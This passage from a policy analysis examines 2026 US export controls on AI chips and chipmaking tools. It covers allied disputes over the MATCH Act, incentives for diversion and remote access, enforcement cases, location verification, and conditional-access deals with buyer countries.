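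The agreement weakened as members asked for exceptions, which reached thousands a year in the 1970s. The Nixon administration, for example, let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. As the United States requested more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the rules altogether. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States also pushed for wider controls, even on ordinary personal computers, and its allies resented losing more sales.

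The best-known violation came to light in 1987, when US intelligence analysts found unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter propellers. These made the submarines harder for NATO to track.

Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but it changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling them similar machines. Cooperation breaks down the same way in the payoff table, because a company that sees others selling no longer expects its own restraint to protect anyone.

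Allies' agreement is more likely to break down if sales can be kept secret. If a sale stays hidden for five years, the seller earns 7 a year before the other country responds, and the minimum value of *d* rises from 33 percent to 80 percent. Allies therefore need to share information about sales as well as agree on a list.

Washington's own exceptions again make it harder to persuade allies. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security was licensing AI chips for China while members of Congress were asking allies to give up sales of chipmaking tools. A Dutch minister defending ASML's sales can reasonably ask why Nvidia should keep its Chinese customers, though there is a case for treating tools differently, since a tool can help China make chips for years.

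### The MATCH Act and the allies' replies

The United States has already applied its rules directly to allied companies. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools even when they are shipped from South Korea, and left open an exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would do the same for more tools. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, allied governments, including the Dutch and Japanese, would have 150 days to match US limits on selling and repairing advanced chipmaking tools in China. The Commerce Department would then have to extend US controls to equipment from any country that had not done so. The act would also cover more of ASML's DUV machines and tighten the rules on maintaining those already in China.

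American toolmakers would benefit, since they already face restrictions that their foreign competitors do not. Their commercial interest fits the security goal better than Nvidia's does here, because they gain when China gets fewer tools.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. It joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply, in June (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, 2026). Dutch ministers were in Washington that same week to discuss the bill, their second visit in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026). The Dutch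 parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly argues that restrictions would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. ASML has the same reason to say this as Nvidia had when it warned about Huawei. The argument is weak for EUV machines, since China has gone without them for years and SMIC still lags far behind TSMC. It is more plausible for the older DUV machines, which are easier to copy.

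Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage. But the American complaint is about sales that European law allows, so it stands even if he is right about leakage. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was preparing for the bill to pass. If Europe retaliated, Washington would lose more by using threats to enforce a common policy.

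On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a Democratic senator's view that the act was too broad and might be left out of the annual defence bill. House Republicans included the act in the bill text they released the same day. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying the new version is softer. It would still ban exports to China of several important tools that use US technology, which companies may now sell there.

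The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to argue against the act in Washington on 9 and 10 December. His government objects that the Netherlands must decide its own export policy, and more time or a formal say over the list of tools might resolve that objection. Neither would replace ASML's lost sales, because the company loses the same Chinese orders whether the Dutch or the US government forbids them.

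## Who has a reason to watch where chips go and who uses them

Even if the United States and its allies agreed on every sale, a chip could end up with a user none of them had approved. A server sold lawfully in Singapore can change owners and cross a border, or it can stay in Singapore while a customer in Shenzhen uses it remotely. The companies best placed to notice the resale or remote use usually earn money from the sale.

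*Diversion* is the unlawful movement of chips to a user or country that the licence did not allow. *Remote access* means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network, without owning or importing them. If a Malaysian data centre buys 1,000 H200s and sends them on to Shanghai without a licence, that is diversion. If a Shanghai company instead rents the chips and logs in from China, they never leave Malaysia, and US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein.

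A Chinese AI model trained on Nvidia's best chips is therefore not proof of smuggling, because its developer may have rented them.

### What each party gains, risks and can see

Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or go through distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

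| Party | Gain from a doubtful sale | Loss if the sale comes to light | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its normal profit | Government trust; future licences; possible fines | Its direct customers, but little after a resale |
| Server builder | Its profit on the server | Its chip supply; fines; charges against staff | Serial numbers, delivery addresses and repair requests |
| Reseller | The extra amount a restricted buyer will pay | Its business; fines or prison, if US authorities can reach it | The actual buyer |
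| Data-centre operator | Rent | Access to new American chips | Who pays, and how many chips each customer uses |
| Transit state | Trade, investment and tax | Easy access to American chips for all its companies | Customs and company records; premises its police can enter |

The reseller often knows the most about where chips go and has the least to lose. It also collects most of the premium that Chinese buyers pay. If a Chinese buyer pays double for a server, Nvidia still receives only its usual price. Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so it could have sold the same chip to someone else. A doubtful sale therefore adds little to its profit, but investigating every customer costs money and slows sales.

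The law gives chipmakers only a limited reason to investigate. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and under BIS guidance exporters may not avoid liability by staying ignorant. But a company that learns more about its customers takes on more legal risk, since it can no longer say it did not know.

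Transit states have a similar problem. Singapore and Malaysia earn money from the data centres and trading companies they host, while any harm to American security falls on others. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to change that incentive with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. The rule already requires licences for most AI chip exports to both countries and three others. The requirement also burdens honest companies there, which gives them a reason to press their own governments for better enforcement.

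### When the threat of a penalty is enough

A seller that cares only about money will obey the rules if

p × F > G

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities catch the seller, *F* is what the seller loses if caught, and *G* is how much more the seller earns from diversion than from a lawful sale.

In this invented example, a reseller has servers worth $20 million. It would make $1 million in profit by selling them lawfully and $5 million by diverting them, so *G* is $4 million.

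| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Gain, G | Loss if caught, F | Chance of being caught, p | Expected loss, p × F | Reseller's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks | 4 | 20 | 10% | 2 | Divert |
| More checks | 4 | 20 | 25% | 5 | Obey |
| More checks, higher prices in China | 12 | 20 | 25% | 5 | Divert |
| More checks, front company with few assets | 4 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | Divert |

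When export controls make chips scarcer in China, diverting them becomes more tempting, so enforcement has to be stronger. If the extra profit from diversion rises from $4 million to $12 million, the authorities have to catch more than 60 percent of diverted sales, rather than 20 percent, to deter them. Server prices in mainland China rose sharply in 2026.

A front company cannot lose more than it has. With $3 million in assets, it would still profit even if the authorities caught it every time. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $40 million on a $20 million sale, but the government cannot collect that from a company that doesn't have it. The act also allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, but this deters only people whom American or cooperating police can arrest.

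The economic case for making larger companies responsible for their resellers is that firms like Dell and Nvidia can pay a fine and want to stay in business for decades. Even a small chance of being caught therefore matters to them.

### What US prosecutors allege

In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged under the Trump administration in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The table, which rests entirely on allegations, includes three of the criminal cases and two matters in which the available record shows no charges.

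| Case | Alleged or reported size | Parties | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Exports over 33 months, from October 2022 to July 2025 | Two Chinese nationals living in California | Charged |
| Super Micro, 2026 | – | Three men affiliated with the server builder, including an executive and another senior employee | Indicted |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Owner of a California server business | Indicted and arrested |
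| Megaspeed | $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, not all of them suspect | Singapore cloud company | On the Entity List; under criminal investigation; denies wrongdoing |
| Buyers named in Nvidia's licence applications | – | Possible smuggling fronts, according to a House committee | BIS approved some of the applications |

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes the two California cases, in which investigators reconstructed the shipments from business records months or years later. Such delays favour the buyer. If a chip stays useful to a leading AI developer for about four years, a buyer who received one at the start of the alleged Los Angeles scheme had it for more than two thirds of that time before prosecutors filed charges. Punishing the seller does not recover the chip, though it may deter other sellers.

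The number of defendants is little help in estimating *p*, because nobody knows how many diversions the authorities missed. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The two departments also had a reason to present their record favourably, since they issued the statement while Congress and the press were asking why they had not acted sooner against Megaspeed. They said fines had grown eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but that figure covers export control cases of every kind.

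The defendants in the Super Micro case may have had different interests from their employer. A manager can earn a bonus from a large order, while the company risks losing its supply of Nvidia chips if the order turns out to be unlawful. A company that wants to prevent diversion therefore has to watch its own sales staff as well as its customers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang, who ran the company, helped to broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A cloud company has a lawful use for that many chips, and before November 2026 it could generally have rented them to Chinese customers. The size of these deals therefore does not show how many chips, if any, Megaspeed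 diverted.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore's police found no offence but warned her and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue. Singapore can help US agents inspect a building without having a case under its own law.

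BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place.

A listing can raise the expected penalty for diversion without a trial, because BIS needs to show only a risk. It also punishes innocent companies if BIS is wrong. The 17 months between the inspection and the listing suggest that BIS was in no hurry, though it may have waited to avoid interfering with the criminal investigation.

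The case also exposed a conflict of interest at Nvidia. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the board brought him back less than two weeks later, hours before BIS published the listing. The relationship does not show that he knew of any diversion, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed while he was in charge. But an executive with a personal tie to a customer has a private reason not to question that customer's orders, and staff may hesitate to question them in his place. A compliance officer who reports to the board and can stop any sale would reduce that risk.

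### Possible fronts among the licensed buyers

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's claim that BIS approved sales to possible smuggling fronts remains unproven. Neither the committee's suspicion nor a licence is proof of who controls a buyer.

A licence can weaken the exporter's reason to keep checking on its customer. Once BIS has approved a named customer, Nvidia can point to the approval if the chips later disappear, and it remains at risk mainly if it knew or should have known that the application was false. BIS in turn relies on what the exporter tells it about the customer, so each can assume that the other has done the harder checks.

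Avellar and Grunewald recommend automated searches of company records for hidden owners before a sale. These searches can identify a front company that shares directors with a company on the Entity List, but they cannot show what a legitimate buyer will do with its chips a year later.

### How location checks, registries and inspections change the calculation

Grunewald works at IAPS, which favours stronger enforcement. Grunewald's paper with Avellar rates ten ways the government could start checking on exported chips within about a year. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

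| Check | Rated effectiveness | Party with more reason to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Exporter |
| Searching customers' ownership and business records | Medium | Exporter and reseller |
| Live video tours of data centres | Medium | Operator |
| Audits of how much computing power each customer receives | Medium | Operator |
| Visits by inspectors | High | Operator and reseller |
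| Short-notice requests to send back particular chips | High | Operator and reseller |
| Measuring how fast a chip replies to a trusted server | High | Everyone who handles the chip |

**Registries.** An inspector needs a list of the chips that should be at a site to tell whether any are missing. BIS knows how many chips each licence and export filing covers, but its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require owners to list the chips they currently hold. Operators with Data Center Validated End User status already keep such lists and report twice a year. If every owner had to register serial numbers, a reseller could no longer claim that it had lost track of a server, and a false entry would have to match the supposed buyer's entry.

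Given such a list, inspectors need to check surprisingly few chips. Suppose an operator has secretly sent away 5 percent of its 10,000 chips, and an inspector checks 60 serial numbers at random. The chance of finding at least one chip missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

The number of visits matters more. If inspectors visit one site in ten each year, they have about a 9.5 percent chance of catching this operator in a given year, and the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter the operator.

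BIS cannot easily make more visits. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for the 2027 financial year, roughly what Nvidia takes in every nine hours, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close the gap in resources. They would therefore let accredited private auditors do much of the checking. No accreditation system exists yet, and any such system would need to stop exporters from seeking out lenient auditors. The January 2026 rule, which lets BIS disqualify a testing laboratory for any reason, offers a possible model.

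Inspectors can also be fooled. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Super Micro indictment describes non-working replicas that stood in for servers already in China. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs and confirm the identity of anyone who shows them around.

**Location verification.** A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

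maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The person running the check must allow for ordinary delays, and each millisecond of allowance adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty about the chip's location. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated an ordinary 5G connection and found that the timing of genuine replies varied by 39 milliseconds, enough for the check to mistake a chip in Shanghai for one in Singapore.

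Their own design puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package and reduces the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 260 kilometres. It has only been tested in simulation, and it would need new chips and a private 5G station at every data centre. Avellar and Grunewald prefer a simpler version that uses security features in existing chips. This version would reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, but a registered chip's unexplained failure to respond could prompt an inspection.

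The 5G design also lets a chip compute only while it holds a short-lived digital permit, which it renews by passing the location check. Most of the other checks raise the chance of catching the seller, while a permit would lower the gain from diversion, because a buyer will not pay much for a chip that stops working. It could deter even a front company with no assets.

### Chipmakers' objections and the Chip Security Act

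The Chip Security Act, now in the annual defence bill, would require location tracking or stock checks for exported AI chips. Nvidia already offers an optional service that reports on a customer's chips, but the customer can switch it off, so it is of little use against dishonest customers.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit built-in ways to disable a chip or secretly access it. This is a serious objection to the permit system, where a fault or an attack could stop thousands of chips in a hospital or a bank. It is a weaker objection to a location check that cannot switch anything off, and weaker still to counting serial numbers.

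Customers may distrust tracking even if it is safe. China's internet regulator cited American proposals for location tracking when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, so a legal requirement could give Beijing another reason to discourage purchases. Nvidia would lose those sales. For the US government, losing an honest buyer in India or Brazil to another supplier matters more than losing a buyer who planned to divert the chips. Few other suppliers have chips to spare now.

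A third objection is that chipmakers do not control what happens after a resale. But they choose their distributors and could refuse to supply any that will not report serial numbers and buyers. Nvidia is in a strong position to insist on such reporting while its chips are scarce.

A legal requirement that covers both Nvidia and AMD also keeps either from losing customers to the other over tracking. If Nvidia alone tracked its chips, a customer who disliked tracking could go to AMD, and Nvidia would have collected information that made it liable without preventing the diversion. The choice between requiring tracking and requiring stock checks will matter, because a chipmaker can satisfy a duty to check stock with occasional visits arranged in advance, which would do little to raise the chance of detection.

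### Why a security plan is hard to enforce in China

The security plan that the January 2026 rule requires from a Chinese recipient could be excellent and still be impossible to enforce.

BIS has no power to enter buildings in China. In Singapore, its agents inspected Megaspeed with local officers, but Chinese officials have little reason to help BIS find out whether a Chinese company serves the Chinese armed forces. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without the Chinese government's approval, so even an honest recipient might be unable to show BIS its customer records.

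The exporter has a contract with the recipient and could demand information. Its main sanction is to stop selling, but this costs the exporter money and has less effect once the chips have arrived. A fine has little effect on a company with no assets abroad, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Both *p* and *F* in the deterrence condition are close to zero for a recipient that expects no further deliveries.

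Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have more to lose, because they do business abroad and want more chips. The threat of being put on the Entity List may restrain them in ordinary commercial dealings, but probably not if the Chinese government told them to serve a military customer, since disobeying Beijing would hurt them more than losing American supplies.

Licence conditions could help more if BIS released chips in small batches and made each batch depend on evidence about the last. Location checks would show whether the chips were still at the declared address, but neither measure would show who was using them.

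### The November 2026 control on rented computing power

Since 19 November 2026, US rules have also covered some remote access, though the new control still applies to the movement of chips, not to computing services themselves. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre, in any location, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

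The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up over all the chips concerned. For the H200, that works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

An operator can therefore supply at most 757 H200s to such customers without the licence. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, or $23 million at $30,000 per chip. For Nvidia's B300, which is 3.54 times as fast, the limit is about 215 chips.

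The limit is low for a leading AI company but still allows serious work. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. On 757 chips, the same job would take roughly five months at the same efficiency. The rule would slow the training of a model that size and prevent the much larger runs that leading developers now do.

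An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one system over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as one.

Under the knowledge standard, Nvidia needs the licence if it knows at the time of export that the operator will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. If the operator signs up such customers later, the operator needs the licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Chip exporters and operators must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. These rules put more of the burden on operators, who can see who pays for the chips and have a strong reason to comply because they need American chips for their next expansion.

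Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about whether some earlier arrangements were lawful, so operators may also worry about what they admit by applying.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in online shops, do not need the licence. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. ByteDance could therefore keep using rented chips to choose TikTok videos. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on what a customer uses them for. Outsiders find this harder to check than any other fact about a customer, and an operator can count a customer's chips much more easily than it can tell what they are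 calculating.

### Who loses when Chinese tenants have to leave

An operator's loss depends on whether it can find other tenants. Suppose it rents 2,000 H200s to a Chinese company at an invented price of $2 an hour each, or $35 million a year. Without a licence, it can leave 757 chips with that company and has to find new tenants for the other 1,243, which bring in $21.8 million a year. If the new tenants pay 10 percent less, the operator loses $2.2 million a year. If those chips stand idle for six months, it loses $10.9 million.

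In late 2026 most operators can probably find new tenants for good chips. Operators that built a site for a single Chinese customer, in a place that suits few others, are in a worse position, much as Nvidia was with the H20. They may also have borrowed money expecting years of rent.

Chipmakers lose orders from operators whose plans depended on Chinese tenants, but while chips are scarce they can sell most of those chips elsewhere.

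Chinese tenants of foreign data centres lose the most. They could use chips there that Washington would not license for China, and their alternatives are poor because Beijing restricts imports of the H200 and Huawei has no chips to spare. Companies that run finished models can move to Huawei more easily than those that train new ones. Smaller tenants can stay below the threshold.

Some customers that the rule does not cover may still have to move. An operator that cannot quickly tell who owns a start-up in Singapore may turn it away instead of paying lawyers to find out, much as American suppliers dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed.

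For American security, one advantage of renting chips over selling them is that an operator can end a customer's access in minutes, whereas nobody can remotely switch off an H200 in Shenzhen. The customer would keep any model it had already trained, but it would lose the computing power to run that model or train the next one. BIS could use licences to preserve this advantage, such as by approving a customer on condition that the operator reports how many chips the customer uses. If BIS refuses nearly every application, Chinese companies will have more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and American officials will know less about what those companies are doing.

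The two rules of 2026 are poorly coordinated on this point. They give a Chinese company a better chance of a licence for H200s in a Shenzhen data centre than in its own data centre in Malaysia. Yet BIS can inspect a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia if the Malaysian government agrees, and the owner depends on future American chips. BIS has neither advantage in Shenzhen.

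## What buyer countries gain and give up for access

US officials can inspect a data centre in Malaysia only because the Malaysian government lets them in. Buyer countries offer that kind of help partly to keep receiving chips. *Conditional access* is permission to buy chips in return for commitments on security, investment or foreign policy. The buying company, its government or both may make these commitments.

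Under free trade, a buyer pays the price and owes the seller's government nothing more. Allies take on obligations to each other that don't depend on any one purchase. Conditional access is more one-sided, because the United States can change the terms by publishing a rule. It also doesn't give the buyer *sovereignty over computing*, the ability to build and run computing power without another state's permission. A Brazilian company can own a data centre in Brazil and still need US approval for every new chip.

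The United States asked for such commitments before it proposed a worldwide system. In October 2024 BIS began letting approved foreign data centres receive chips under one general authorisation instead of a licence for each shipment. The host country had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

### How much a country will concede

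A buyer country gains from accepting the conditions when

value of the chips − price − cost of the conditions > net gain from the best alternative

The table applies this to an invented country. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Option | Value of the computing | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed American chips, before conditions | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Chinese chips | 65 | 45 | 20 |
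| Rented American cloud services | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| Open-weight models on older chips | 35 | 15 | 20 |

The best alternative is American cloud services, with a net gain of 25, so the country should accept conditions that cost it up to 25. If Chinese chips improved until their computing was worth 85, they would bring a net gain of 40, and the country would accept conditions costing no more than 10.

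All the alternatives to licensed American chips have drawbacks in 2026. Huawei cannot meet demand in China, and BIS warned in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips might break US rules. A country that rents from an American cloud company avoids the licence application, but the company keeps the chips and can end the service. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, keep working whatever Washington decides, though older chips run the largest ones slowly or not at all. Washington can therefore ask for a lot in return for access now, but its bargaining position will weaken if Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario assumes.

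### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set terms for the whole world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting destinations that accepted security measures get the best American chips and models.

| Tier | Countries | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted for companies based there |
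| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Poland and Switzerland | National limits, with larger amounts for approved companies |
| Third | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The basic limit for a middle-tier country was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million up to the end of 2027. In H200s, that is

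790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 49,899

A government could double its country's chip limit by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H200s per company per year, needed no licence and did not count towards the limit. A company from a middle-tier country that met US security standards could apply for a special status and buy roughly 320,000 chips over two years.

Large cloud companies based in first-tier countries could get a broader status, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million identical chips could therefore have put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

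Middle-tier governments objected that the rule limited their access to chips even though the United States hadn't accused them of any wrongdoing. The rule also put ten European Union members in the first tier and seventeen in the middle one, although goods are supposed to move freely within the EU. A Polish start-up could have faced a limit that didn't apply to a German competitor. The European Commission argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest.

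Nvidia objected because the rule would have capped sales to customers who posed no obvious threat, and Microsoft warned that middle-tier countries would turn to China. The warning was a weak forecast for 2025 and 2026, when Huawei had few chips to spare. It was more reasonable for long-term decisions, since a government choosing suppliers for a ten-year programme has to consider whether it will still be able to buy from them.

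### Drafts that put a price on large orders

After the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it negotiated separately with the countries that wanted the most chips and worked on a general replacement. A final rule from BIS, "AI Action Plan Implementation", reached the White House for review in February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). BIS had earlier described its plan as a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI securely abroad.

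Press reports in early March described a draft rule with requirements that rose with the size of the order. Small installations would have had a simpler review. For orders of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's latest chips, the foreign government would have had to give security guarantees or invest in American AI data centres. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule from review later that month.

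The United States never adopted a general rule that tied large orders to investment, although it had already made such bargains with individual governments. With a published scale, Brazil or Indonesia would have known how much they had to invest to place a large order. In separate negotiations, the United States can ask each country for whatever it can afford, and a rich country can offer more than its neighbours.

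According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including many in the Middle East, and added five countries because of the risk of diversion.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have money and cheap energy but no leading chipmaker, so they have much to gain from a deal. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. During President Trump's visit in May, the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati AI company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The UAE also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

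Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May 2025 and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. That month the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

If each GB300 counts as one B300, which has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, each company's allowance was

35,000 × 3.54 = 123,900 H200s

That is about two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for a whole middle-tier country, but only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the May reports described for G42. The investment pledge therefore did not bring immediate approval for everything the UAE wanted.

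The Gulf states give up less than the amounts they pledge. A sovereign wealth fund that invests in the United States still owns its investments, and it would have made some of them anyway. Suppose a fund moves $10 billion into American data centres, where it earns 7 percent a year instead of the 8 percent it could earn elsewhere. The investment condition costs the fund $100 million a year. If 35,000 chips cost $50,000 each, or $1.75 billion in total, the condition adds about 6 percent to that price for each year the money stays invested there.

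The security commitments changed more. US officials had worried about G42's business with Chinese companies, including Huawei. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the deal included an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments had helped to shape. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and was already selling its Chinese investments. It later created a set of rules, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, for physical security, cybersecurity and user screening at sites that hold American chips. Humain's chief executive has also promised not to buy from Huawei.

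These commitments to guard buildings and list approved users make diversion harder. Investment in a data centre in Texas does not directly protect a chip in Abu Dhabi, though it may help indirectly, because a state with large assets in the United States has more to lose if a company it owns breaks an agreement. But if investment decides who gets chips, a rich country with weak safeguards can get better access than a poor one with strong safeguards.

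Microsoft's presence gives the US government another source of information. The company has a stake in G42 and needs US licences for its own chips in the UAE, so it has reason to report serious violations, though it may also overlook minor ones because it earns money there.

### Why BIS listed five countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send most AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson reports. BIS reviews applications case by case.

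The reasons for listing are clearer for some countries than for others. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, had affiliates in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Brazil has no such well-known case. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) says the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil, and calls the listing preventive.

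The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for the licence requirement is a data centre that developers are building for ByteDance's TikTok at the port of Pecém in north-eastern Brazil. That project would explain the worry about Chinese users, but it explains less well why the requirement covers all of Brazil. ByteDance already needed a licence for chips in its own data centres abroad, because its headquarters are in China. The new requirement also applies to a Brazilian university with no Chinese partners.

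| Government | Response in November and early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Defends its reputation; studies the rule; seeks a trusted route for legitimate companies |
| Malaysia | Tells data centres to comply; asks for importers' names; rejects limits on Chinese investment |
| Thailand | Says it was prepared; promises closer checks on data centres |
| Indonesia | Reviews the rule and consults industry |
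| Brazil | Assesses the impact |

None of the five refused to cooperate. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, as saying, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods". Indonesia asked its data-centre industry about the effect on operations and investment. In Brazil, President Lula's government was still assessing the restriction, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

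### Who gains from the exclusion for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting duties. Queiroz describes monthly reports that list the chips, their computing power and quantities, and the companies involved.

An unnamed industry source told The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) that Amazon, Microsoft and Google could benefit most. Thai companies may have to wait for licences, while Chinese cloud providers may have trouble expanding with American chips. Some customers may move to American providers because their supply looks more certain.

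Even an application that BIS eventually approves can be expensive. Suppose a Thai operator and an American one each order 2,000 H200s, which they will rent out for an invented $2 an hour per chip. If the Thai operator waits 91 days longer for its licence, it loses

2,000 × $2 × 24 × 91 = $8.7 million

in rent. It may also lose the customers who would have paid it. The American company does not need to offer a better service to win them.

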